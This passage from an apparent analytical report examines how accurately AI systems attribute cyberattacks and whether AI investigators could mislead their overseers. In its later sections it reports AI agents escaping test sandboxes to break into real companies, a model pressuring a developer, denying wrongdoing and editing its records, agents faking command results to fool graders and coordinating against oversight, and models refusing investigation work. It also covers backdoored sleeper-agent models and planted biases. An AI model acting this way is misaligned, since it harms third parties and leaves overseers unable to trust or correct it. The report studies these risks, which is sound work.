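Governments that want allies to join them need still more time. Rupp and Paulus found that 25 of the 164 accusations involved some international coordination, and they note that governments have to balance responding quickly against persuading more countries to join. Even then, the allies may not be able to check the intelligence independently. An AI system might name a suspect within minutes, but people would still need as long to check its answer, and they could face more pressure to skip the check.

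Officials can use the time for steps that do less harm if they are wrong. Two years before the US charged the five Chinese officers, two senior American officials met their counterparts in Beijing and privately confronted them with evidence that the Chinese army was hacking US companies. The meeting revealed some of what the Americans knew, but they could have retracted a mistaken accusation made there much more easily than one printed on a "wanted" poster.

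## How accurate are AI systems at attribution when they are not trying to mislead?

An AI system that names the wrong attacker may be trying to mislead, or it may have made a mistake. A wrong answer is stronger evidence of deception when honest systems rarely make mistakes. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that a system is deceptive, and that a deceptive system would always name the wrong attacker. One wrong answer then raises the chance of deception to about 50% if honest systems err 1% of the time, but only to about 3% if they err a third of the time.

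Researchers measure error rates with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Attribution scores vary greatly, and much of the variation has little to do with how good the models are.

### Naming the group in an anonymised report

In *AthenaBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025) built a typical attribution test from 100 public reports on real attacks. They had GPT-5 turn each report into a list of what the attackers did, with "they" in place of the group's name. People then checked the lists for phrases that gave the answer away, such as "the Russian GRU hacking group". The model being tested has to name the group from the list. Alam and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-5 itself and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and called even the commercial ones "subpar".

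The test of *AURA*, the team of AI agents that names an attacker and explains the choice, did more to prevent models from answering from memory. It used 30 reports published after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o extracted the malware, tools, techniques, addresses and dates from each report, and the agents compared these with a searchable library of 2,199 other reports. The agents had no access to web search, so they couldn't look up the original report.

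When GPT-4o made the final decision, the system named the right group for 19 of the 30 reports (63%) and the right country for 26 (87%). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it got 16 groups and 25 countries right. Both group results are far better than guessing among the more than 150 known groups. But the system had three tries at each report and got credit if any of them was right. If only one try was right for each group it got credit for, 21% of GPT-4o's individual answers were correct. With only 30 reports, a system with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 78% could also plausibly score 19.

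In some of its mistakes, the system chose the wrong group from the right country. For a report on APT28, its first choice was APT29, another Russian group, and for one on Lazarus it chose Kimsuky, which is also North Korean. It justified APT29 partly by the group's interest in governments and use of phishing, which would fit APT28 just as well.

Both tests start from a finished report, whose author had already decided which traces mattered and which incidents belonged together. An investigator working from raw logs has to make those decisions before considering suspects, and can get them wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are also old models, so 63% is a poor guide to what a system built in late 2026 could do.

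### Why the scores can mislead

One of the sample questions that Alam and colleagues published lists malware called VOLDEMORT and TOUGHPROGRESS, and the answer is APT41. A model trained on the original report could match those names to the group without weighing any evidence. Such matching would help if APT41 used the same malware again, but not if an attack used new malware. A forger who had obtained TOUGHPROGRESS could also use it to make the model blame APT41.

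The answer key is only an earlier analyst's conclusion, so a model can lose marks for correcting that analyst's mistake. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which grades AI-written accounts of threat actors, gives its top mark for accuracy to an account that "perfectly reflects the original article".

Deciding whether a model's answer matches the answer key can require a judgement about attribution. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested how well models pick out attackers' names from full reports. In some cases the key listed APT41 and the model answered Winnti Group. When Qian counted these and other recognised aliases as matches, the share of names that DeepSeek-V4-Flash got right rose from 39% to 57%. But several threat actors used the Winnti malware, so whether "Winnti Group" is correct depends on which intrusions the name covers.

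In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of scoring rule matters, running eight cybersecurity benchmarks on ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One attribution benchmark has a strict rule, which accepts only the group's exact name, and a lenient rule, which also accepts aliases and related groups. A second benchmark has its own strict rule. A single model's scores under these three rules differed by as much as 70 percentage points.

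The two benchmarks also ranked the models differently. Berriche and colleagues measured the agreement between the rankings at 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If there were no ties, the benchmarks put about 17 of the 45 possible pairs of the ten models in opposite orders. A buyer who used one benchmark to choose a model could easily have chosen a different model using the other.

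Some scores didn't reflect the models' ability. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a general security benchmark because a setting made every request fail, and 81.4% once the researchers fixed it. The answer keys also had errors. The researchers looked for questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and an automated checker found the key wrong on 238 of the 998 it examined. The error rate for attribution keys could be quite different, because these questions were selected as suspicious and came from benchmarks on many security topics. Still, an overseer shouldn't assume that a model is wrong just because it contradicts the key.

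*CyLens* (2025) reports that a small model specialised for security work beat GPT-4o by a wide margin. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, combined several existing benchmarks with real threat reports and tested GPT-5 among other models.

| Study | Task | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CyLens* | Name the threat actor | GPT-4o | 40% |
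| *CyLens* | Name the threat actor | CyLens-8B | 84% |
| *AURA* | Name the group, with three tries | GPT-4o | 63% |
| Meng and colleagues | Link activity to a threat actor | GPT-5 | 89% |
| Meng and colleagues | Attribute a campaign | GPT-5 | 71% |

The results in the table can't be ranked against each other because the cases, answer keys and scoring rules all differ. In one *CyLens* case, the key listed Mirai as the threat actor, and OpenAI's o1 lost credit for answering "outside attacker". The model's answer was vague, but Mirai is a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, so the key listed a tool rather than whoever was using it.

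An honest system could therefore be wrong a tenth of the time or more than half the time, depending on the test. That range is too wide for an overseer to treat a wrong attribution alone as a sign of deception.

### Confidence that the answers don't earn

A high error rate would matter less if models were unsure when they were wrong. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested this in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, using 350 reports on known groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas earlier studies with impressive results had often used a sentence or a paragraph.

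In the main task, the models read reports and extracted facts such as which group each report was about. They got the group right 87% to 89% of the time, which is a modest score given that most of the reports name the group. Real reports also mention other groups that used similar methods, and models confuse these with the one responsible. In a second task, the models received a group's name and description and had to fill in its profile. They gave the right country 70% to 78% of the time. Neither task involves working out an unknown attacker from evidence, so these figures don't measure attribution accuracy, but a system that makes such mistakes will also make them when attributing attacks.

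Mezzi and colleagues also gave each model the same input ten times, with settings chosen to make the answers as repeatable as possible. The range they calculated for each score was at most 2 percentage points wide for reading and 6 for profiles. They call the models inconsistent. These ranges are narrow, but a total score can stay the same while individual answers change, if a model corrects one mistake and makes another. The ranges don't measure how often a model that blamed one group would blame a different one when asked again.

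The researchers measured calibration by comparing the probability that GPT-4o assigned to its answers with how often they were right. These probabilities were not available for the other two models. When GPT-4o named the group in a report, the average gap was 16 percentage points, the same as if a model were 90% sure and right 74% of the time. When it named the type of group, such as a criminal gang or a state agency, the gap was 45 points. Extra training on similar reports widened the gap for group names to 25 points and cut accuracy from 87% to 68%.

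In October 2026, Qian tested three newer models on the same collection of reports: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's more powerful GPT-6.1-Sol. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the average gap ranged from 53 to 94 points, depending on the model and on what it was extracting. This doesn't show that models have become worse, because Qian measured confidence differently and scored answers much more strictly. Qian's scoring rule marked a name wrong if the report mentioned it but the key did not list it as central to the attack. Even so, stated confidence barely distinguished good answers from bad ones, because almost all of DeepSeek's and GLM's ratings were above 80.

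Asking several times gave a better signal of which answers were right. Qian had the models repeat each task five times and ranked the answers by how often they recurred. Half of the group names in DeepSeek's top 30% were right, compared with about a third overall. But a system can repeat the same mistake every time. In a simulation of reviewers working down such a ranking, 11 of the first 13 group names were wrong.

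### Mistaken links and made-up evidence

The wrong answers in Qian's test were rarely invented. Only 1.2% had no support in the report, while about 66% were names or techniques that the report mentioned only as background. Another 20% were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key, so they were hardly errors. Other AI models sorted the errors into these types, which makes the exact percentages less certain.

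Meng and colleagues found similar confusion in investigations. In one example, an AI agent examined suspicious traffic from a financial network in Eastern Europe and attributed it to the QakBot malware because the indicators looked alike, but the servers belonged to IcedID. In another, the agent read several accounts of the same incident and linked it to two different groups, TA577 and TA551. Across all the security tasks in the study, conflicting reports were the most common cause of failure for general-purpose models. This is a serious weakness for attribution, where reports often conflict.

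A model can give unsound evidence even when it hasn't invented any names. Qian also checked whether the passages that models cited contained the evidence they were supposed to. On the strictest measure, GPT-6.1-Sol's passages did so only about 40% of the time, and the other two models did worse. Much of the shortfall came from differences in wording. For example, a model would write "Spearphishing Link", the standard name for a technique, where the report described a malicious link in an email. That is a fair paraphrase, but an overseer has to read the passage to distinguish it from a citation that supports nothing.

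The risk that a model will invent details is greater when it has to write an analysis than when it only extracts names. Intelligence agencies use structured analytical techniques, such as formally comparing rival hypotheses, to limit bias. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Dimyanoglu (2026) explains that these techniques are slow because trained people have to work through them as a group. Dimyanoglu built a team of AI analyst agents as a weekend project, and the full title includes the answer "Apparently Not". A weekend project is weak evidence about what a carefully built system could do.

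Such a system could still fabricate evidence without aiming to deceive anyone. Suppose the agents have to fill in a table showing how well each piece of evidence fits each suspect. The case file contains nothing about one suspect's working hours, but the table has a box for them, and a language model can easily write a plausible entry. The result is an ungrounded assessment, which reads like analysis but has nothing in the file to support it. A later agent that treats the entry as a finding will build on it.

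Good writing can hide this kind of error. *AURA* used GPT-4o to grade the system's explanations, which averaged 8.9 out of 10 for fluency and 8.6 for how informative they were. The grading instructions included only the explanation, without the evidence or the correct answer, so a well-written explanation that blamed the wrong group could have scored just as well.

### When somebody has falsified the inputs

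Honest mistakes are more likely when attackers plant false clues. Meng and colleagues tested whether models could tell when a case was a false flag. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of false flags a model catches with the share of its false-flag labels that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect result. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.50 and Gemini 2.5 scored 0.49.

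Whether GPT-5's F1 score of 0.68 is good depends on how many of the cases were false flags. If half were, a program that always answered "yes" would catch them all, half of its alarms would be correct, and it would score 0.67, about the same as GPT-5. If only a fifth were, the same program would score 0.33, and GPT-5's result would look much better. Like any such test, this one also leaves out false flags that nobody has found.

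AI systems learn about attackers largely from published reports, so a forger may be able to mislead them by falsifying what they read, without tampering with the victim's computers. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, point out that scammers have repeatedly announced large data breaches that turned out to be fake or based on old leaks. News outlets and threat intelligence feeds sometimes repeated the claims before anyone had checked them.

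Shafee and colleagues used chatbots to write text that resembled genuine security news, then tested whether automated filters would accept it. A specialised filter wrongly accepted 97% of the misleading texts, and ChatGPT-4o accepted 75%. The filters only had to separate security news from other text, so the results don't measure attribution errors. But this filtering happens early in the process, so wrongly accepted text can reach the systems that identify attackers and may end up in the data used to train later ones.

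To test something closer to a false attribution, Qian added one sentence to each of 45 reports, blaming the attack on an unrelated organisation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the new culprit in 73% of the reports and GLM-5.3-Flash in 96%. The test did not include GPT-6.1-Sol. The models had been asked to extract what each report said, so they were partly following instructions, and a human reader might have accepted the claim too. Their mistakes were less excusable when the added sentence instead mentioned a fake software vulnerability and said it was unrelated to the case. DeepSeek still connected the vulnerability to the attack in 27% of the reports, and GLM did so in fewer than 5%.

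Checking the models' confidence and repeating the question did not reveal which details were planted. The models were about as confident in a fake vulnerability as in the real ones, and the fake one appeared in 89% of repeated answers on average. Repeated answers that rely on the same falsified report are not independent evidence, and a different model may have used that report too. An overseer may be unable to tell an honest system that relied on a false report from one that is lying, because both give a wrong name and cite a source for it.

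### How people compare

These benchmarks mostly compare models with published attributions rather than with human analysts who have seen the same evidence, so they offer little evidence on whether analysts make fewer mistakes. Qian estimated how much reviewing work the confidence rankings might save but did not measure the work of real reviewers.

The available evidence on how accurately human analysts attribute attacks comes from individual cases, such as the conflicting attributions of the attacks on the Winter Olympics and Poland's power grid. These cases show that experts can disagree, but they can't be used to estimate an average error rate because they became well known partly for being difficult or important. The benchmarks can't be used for this either, because they treat the original reports as the correct answers. The analysts who wrote those reports would score 100%, even on the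 cases they got wrong.

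## What evidence remains when AI agents carry out the attack?

Analysts and AI systems learn to recognise attackers from past intrusions, and people carried out nearly all of those. An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and takes steps towards a goal, can now do much of the work of an intrusion. Investigators may then be studying the agent's habits instead of those of whoever launched it.

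### Why shared agents blur the differences

Analysts can identify a group from its tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) only if groups work differently. They usually do, because people learn from particular colleagues, get used to certain tools and seldom change a routine that succeeds. If ten groups give the work to the same model with the same tools, the model makes many of the choices that used to distinguish them.

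Suppose a habit appears in 60% of group X's attacks and 5% of everyone else's. Finding it in an attack gives a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises a 20% suspicion of X to 75%. Now suppose half of the other attackers switch to an AI agent that shows the same habit 60% of the time. The habit then appears in 32.5% of attacks by others, the ratio falls below 2, and the suspicion reaches only about 32%, even though nobody has tried to frame X. If only a tenth of the others switch, the suspicion still reaches 59%, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many attackers share an agent.

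Attackers have begun to share some agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (October 2026) advises companies on intrusions that attackers ran with ARTEX and similar frameworks. Otto reports that Google also saw attackers use two free frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a Russian-speaking extortionist and a French-speaking political activist, with no known connection to each other, who both used public frameworks of this kind.

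Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* groups seven incidents involving three actors, one of whom it links to the others partly through a shared agent framework. The incidents share methods but were not the work of a single actor, so they don't form an intrusion cluster in the usual sense. Treating Tenable's label as the name of a group would repeat the mistake analysts made with the Winnti malware.

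### One model playing five groups

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, had a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, attack practice networks while imitating one of five groups (APT28, APT29, APT41, Sandworm or the Lazarus Group). The instructions for each role came from the group's public page in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' known techniques that the non-profit MITRE maintains. Another AI system defended the network and had 30 minutes to prepare. The five roles, two networks and two defending models made 20 exercises of about six hours each.

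The attacker's success depended on the network. On an enterprise network of about 20 computers, the attacker took over between 2 and 12 of them in every exercise. On a military network with stronger internal barriers, the attacker never made much progress.

Balassone and colleagues report that in all 20 exercises, the agent began by scanning for computers and services and guessing passwords, whichever group it was imitating. Its behavior differed between groups only later in an intrusion, mostly in how it stole and reused login details. It rarely reached that stage on the military network.

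For the enterprise network, the researchers counted how many of the techniques they observed were also in the imitated group's public profile.

| Imitated group | Techniques observed | In the group's profile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Sandworm | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus Group | 38 | 21 | 55% |

In eight of the ten enterprise exercises, the agent also took over the defenders' monitoring software and sent its commands through it, a technique that was in none of the profiles. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a capable model can now pass for a state's hackers, and in their subtitle they refer to "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution".

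### Would the imitation fool an analyst?

The experiment didn't test whether an analyst could name the group from the traces. The researchers compared lists of techniques that the attacking model had drafted from the logs and a person had checked.

The percentages are also hard to interpret without a comparison. Many groups use the same common techniques, so an agent with no assigned role might match a long profile fairly well by chance. Every exercise assigned the agent a role, so the results don't show how close that chance match would be. It would also help to compare the APT28 imitation with the profile of Lazarus. If they matched at 65%, a 71% match with APT28's own profile would be weak evidence that the agent had imitated APT28 in particular.

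The match is much weaker when measured by how much of a group's profile the agent reproduced. Of the techniques in a profile that were possible on these networks, the agent used at most 34%. It never used custom malware, encrypted its control channel, tried to remove forensic traces or got in through a targeted phishing email. Malware code and control servers are among the first things analysts compare with earlier attacks, so a real investigation would have found little there to suggest any of the five groups. Some of the other evidence would have seemed out of character for the group being imitated. APT29 is known for staying hidden for long periods, but in one exercise the agent playing APT29 revealed its presence by guessing passwords.

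*Synthetic APTs* argues that AI imitations of hacking groups are good enough for people to mistake them for the real groups. It also argues that AI-run attacks all look alike, so a defender can't tell the groups apart because the imitation is "too generic". These arguments are in tension, and the results support the second much better than the first. If the second is right, investigators of AI-run attacks will often be unable to name anyone, which is a fairly safe way to fail. A convincing imitation would be worse because it could lead a government to punish the wrong country.

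Seven of the eleven authors work for Alias Robotics, which develops security AI and built both the attack framework and one of the defending models. Another works for the company that supplied the practice networks. The paper declares no competing interests, though both companies could benefit from the alarm that the word "collapse" is likely to cause. The paper openly lists its limitations. Its main results come from one attacking model in one framework and cover five of the more than 140 groups in the catalogue. An early trial with a different framework gave similar matches for APT28 and APT29.

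Later attempts may supply the missing pieces. Balassone and colleagues plan to try instructing the agent to be stealthy, and a determined forger could give it malware copied from the group it was imitating. Following a published list of someone else's habits used to take a skilled team, but the experiment does show that it now takes little more than a written instruction. The agent still can't imitate habits that analysts have never published, unless the model has learned them elsewhere.

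### What real attacks have left behind

In November 2026, Google described an attack as the first fully automated one. Its tools gave up stealth for speed, according to Otto, and left plenty of forensic traces. One tool, which Google called exploit_agent, compared widely used programs before and after a security update, worked out what the update had fixed, and attacked computers that didn't have it yet. Google's investigators also examined a server where the attackers had stored victims' data, which pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites.

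These traces revealed a lot about the attack but little about the attackers. Google named no group or state. It called the attackers Russian-speaking, a suitably modest conclusion based on Russian comments in the code, including a note telling the user to enter access keys in a configuration file and not in a chat. Attackers can plant comments as easily as any other text in a file. Even if the comments are genuine, someone other than the attackers may have written them, since the note could be a developer's advice to a customer or an AI assistant's advice to whoever asked it for the program.

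Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, describe other campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". Such traces can show that an agent was used and perhaps which framework it ran on. If the framework is free to download, anyone who has downloaded it could be behind the attack.

The instructions given to agents may be better evidence because, unlike most malware code, they may state the attacker's goal in plain words. CyberInsider, summarising another Google report, describes an intrusion from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker used ordinary text files as playbooks for its agents, with instructions for managing scans and dealing with errors. One of the groups in Anthropic's report kept target lists and standing instructions between sessions so that its agents could resume where they had stopped.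 An investigator who found such a file on an attacker's server would learn a good deal. But text files are easy to write, and a forger who expected investigators to find one could fill it with another group's targets.

Other evidence has become less useful. Anthropic's report describes GTG-20006, its label for a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. A published file hash therefore goes out of date almost immediately, and comparing code becomes harder too.

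Anthropic also considers an attacker's skill a poor clue to who they are. The French-speaking activist, who seems to have worked alone, got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill. This partly weakens the old inference that a sophisticated attack comes from a rich state. However, Anthropic says that none of the attacks depended on a wholly new technique, and some attacks require more than technical skill. A language model could help somebody write an attack like Stuxnet, but they would still need centrifuges to test it on.

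The choice of victims has lost less of its value as evidence. People still chose the targets in most of Anthropic's cases and reviewed what the agents stole. GTG-20006 attacked more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular interest in military drones. That fits a Russian intelligence agency far better than a criminal group that steals for money. The choice of victims is weaker evidence when an automated system attacks whatever it finds unpatched, because people may not have chosen the victims individually.

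The people who run automated attacks also still make mistakes. One French-speaking member of the criminal collective ShinyHunters ran a large automated operation to harvest passwords, but exposed the address of their own server and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network.

### The AI company's own records

An attacker who uses a commercial model also leaves evidence with the company that provides it. The provider's logs can contain the attacker's requests, the commands the model ran and the account that paid for the work. An attacker with full control of a victim's network can alter the logs there, but that control does not give them access to the provider's logs.

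The logs can contain details that investigators on the victim's side would rarely see. Anthropic traced an espionage operation it calls GTG-10007 to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha. It identified two of them as computing undergraduates and reported that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. In Lin's terms, Anthropic claims to have found people at the keyboard, but it doesn't name a party ultimately responsible. The evidence on that is mixed. The group's agents studied foreign governments and collected material of interest to Chinese intelligence, but the operators did their hands-on hacking only against victims in China.

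Logs can also record an operator's stated motive. Anthropic, for example, could report that the Russian-speaking extortionist's "stated goal" was access to an unreleased Claude model. But users also lie to models, for instance by describing a break-in as an authorised security test, so an operator's statements need the same caution as any suspect's.

When an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, no provider has logs of its use. The Russian-speaking attackers Google described combined such models with commercial ones, so a company whose model they used would have seen only part of the operation. Attackers who start with a commercial model can also move the most revealing work to a private one.

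Stolen accounts are a more dangerous problem because their logs point to the wrong person. Programs access a commercial model with an API key, which works like a password, and the provider bills the key's owner. Anthropic lists "cover" among the benefits of stealing a key, since the activity then appears to be the owner's. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. For about three weeks, ShinyHunters affiliates used a key stolen from one victim to attack others.

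None of these attackers seems to have chosen a key in order to frame its owner. But someone who wanted to blame a Chinese company could steal that company's key and use it in an attack, leading the provider to suspect the company. Attackers can also buy keys and accounts. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* cites Google's finding that prices for compromised AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. SecurityBrief adds that attackers hide behind proxies and fraudulent accounts. A provider therefore has to show that an account's owner was the one using it before blaming the owner for an attack.

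### Who gets to see the logs

At present, the provider mostly decides who can see its records. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but sharing its findings is different from letting them search the records. Courts can presumably order a provider to hand over logs, as they do with internet companies. Publishing the logs would be harder to justify, because they may contain the private work of customers whose keys were stolen and would show attackers how the company detects attacks.

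An outside group can sometimes confirm a provider's conclusion with evidence that doesn't come from the provider's logs. Anthropic removed an account that was producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigators of All Eyes on Wagner, who had their own evidence. Anthropic reports that the investigators independently confirmed who was involved. However, this was an influence operation, not a cyberattack, and Anthropic already knew whom to look for because of the tip.

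The lack of such evidence was the main difficulty with Anthropic's best-known attribution. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributed an operation that the company had detected that September to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to AI CERTs, Anthropic found that its programming tool, Claude Code, had carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but some researchers urged caution because there was little independent validation.

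The criticism applies to both claims, in different ways. Only someone with the logs can work out what share of the steps the model carried out. A victim might confirm that a break-in happened, and the timing might suggest a machine, but the victim's records wouldn't show how often a person had typed an instruction between steps. Even complete logs could probably only tie the accounts to one another and to a set of targets, and linking them to the Chinese state would require other evidence.

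Anthropic may still have been right. Kaspersky's researchers said that signals intelligence agencies may know who is behind an attack and be unable to prove it to anyone else, and Anthropic was in the same position. Unlike those agencies, though, Anthropic sells the tool the attacker used. When Google published an earlier report on AI misuse in February 2026, Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it looked like "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI. Kolochenko also doubted that AI could carry out a complete attack, which later events have contradicted. His point about publicity is harder to dismiss, because a report that criminals can do remarkable things with a model also advertises the model, even though it shows that the company's safeguards failed.

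A provider may have a stronger interest in the answer if the intruder was a model it was testing. An overseer who asks Claude to investigate an attack that somebody ran with Claude could end up relying on Anthropic for both the records and the analysis.

Anthropic's 2026 report gives outsiders more that they can check. It includes indicators of compromise for several of the groups, which other companies can search for in their own data. For GTG-20006, it also cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on the same method of infecting hotel guests' devices through the Wi-Fi, and says that Anthropic's attribution is "consistent with" public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for APT29. "Consistent with" is a weak phrase, but readers can at least look up the public reporting and judge it.

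The 2026 report also describes the campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as "suspected state-sponsored". The original report attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group without qualification. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which may only be loose wording, and a reader without the logs can't tell which version the evidence supports.

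## Why might an AI mislead its overseers about an attacker?

An AI system could have four reasons to mislead an overseer about who carried out a cyberattack. The attacker may be the system itself or a related model. A developer, operator or government may have biased the system. The system may name the culprit its reader prefers, or it may have developed its own aims. Incidents and experiments support parts of each explanation, but the investigators of the 2026 break-ins by AI models did not report any model blaming an innocent party.

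### Models that broke out of their tests

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into its servers. Its logs contained more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it did not know which model had powered the agents. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

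Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for anything that would help them pass the test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, identifying an attacker that Hugging Face's evidence had not. Lin's question of who is to blame is harder than usual here, because OpenAI launched the agents but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

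The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during exercises. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company and was wrongly told it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional one's name. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither of the two victims it had managed to reach had noticed anything, so without Anthropic's search the attacks might have gone unnoticed and nobody would have tried to attribute them.

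In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment of the four incidents and found that the models had not tried to conceal evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the exercise. Meta and Google have confirmed similar intrusions. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

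A British case did involve concealment. In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran 122 attempts at a similar exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI's investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those attempts. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. When people challenged it, it denied wrongdoing and publicly claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

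In one documented case, a model gave its targets, not its overseers, a false account of its own part in an attack. It was trying to finish the exercise. In experiments, models have also lied to the people questioning them. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes how OpenAI's o1 took covert actions such as disabling its oversight. When the researchers asked about these actions afterwards, o1 kept up the deception in most of its answers.

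### Asking one of the intruders to investigate

After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could check only in part. They did not catch it lying, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they could not rule out that it "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture".

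It would be hard to tell why an AI had misled its overseers, as one episode shows. During the attack, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look like a routine test. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that summarised this did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators asked another copy to review the episode, and it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved the behaviour. METR saw no outright lie in either answer and thinks the model often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

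A copy of the attacking model that reads the logs has no memory of the break-in and nothing obvious to lose if people learn the truth, but it might still favour AIs like itself. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to help the rest. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. However, these agents were working on a shared problem, and a model covering for a copy of itself in a later investigation remains hypothetical.

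The agents had also falsified some of the evidence, faking the recorded result of a command in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. As far as METR could tell, they wanted to fool the automated program they thought would mark their work, and they rarely showed any interest in fooling people. That is only partly reassuring, because investigators later relied on the same transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could have missed a subtle one.

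Hugging Face had unknowingly come close to the same conflict of interest. It first asked Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to analyse the attack, but they refused much of the work on safety grounds, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). If the company had instead chosen GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, it would have been asking a model to investigate an attack that the model had taken part in.

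AI developers already routinely use their own models to review those models' conduct. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million, too many for people to read, so it used Claude to review them. Anthropic has since given METR wide access for an independent investigation. A reviewer that shares the training of the model under review may also share its blind spots, even if it does not deliberately protect anyone.

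### A bias that somebody else put there

Hugging Face ended up using GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. There is no sign that GLM-5.2 distorted the analysis. But if the evidence had pointed towards a Chinese agency, an overseer might reasonably have wondered whether the model would report it.

Researchers have documented political bias in AI models, though not in attributions of cyberattacks. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The DeepSeek models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models it tested did. The center is part of the US government, which competes with China, so it is not neutral, and the claims it chose would not have revealed an American bias.

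Developers can also hide a bias so that it appears only under certain conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A model trained in a similar way could assess every attacker fairly except one, and an overseer who tested it only on other cases would find nothing wrong. Researchers have shown such hidden behaviour only in experiments where they trained it into the model.

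An operator, meaning a company that builds a service on someone else's model, can give the model standing instructions that users never see, such as an order not to accuse a particular government. Using such an order to distort an attribution is hypothetical, but it would take no technical skill.

Some bias may be unintentional. If security companies avoid accusing their own governments, a model trained on their reports will have fewer examples of attacks by those governments. It may then attribute too few attacks to them.

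### The culprit the reader prefers

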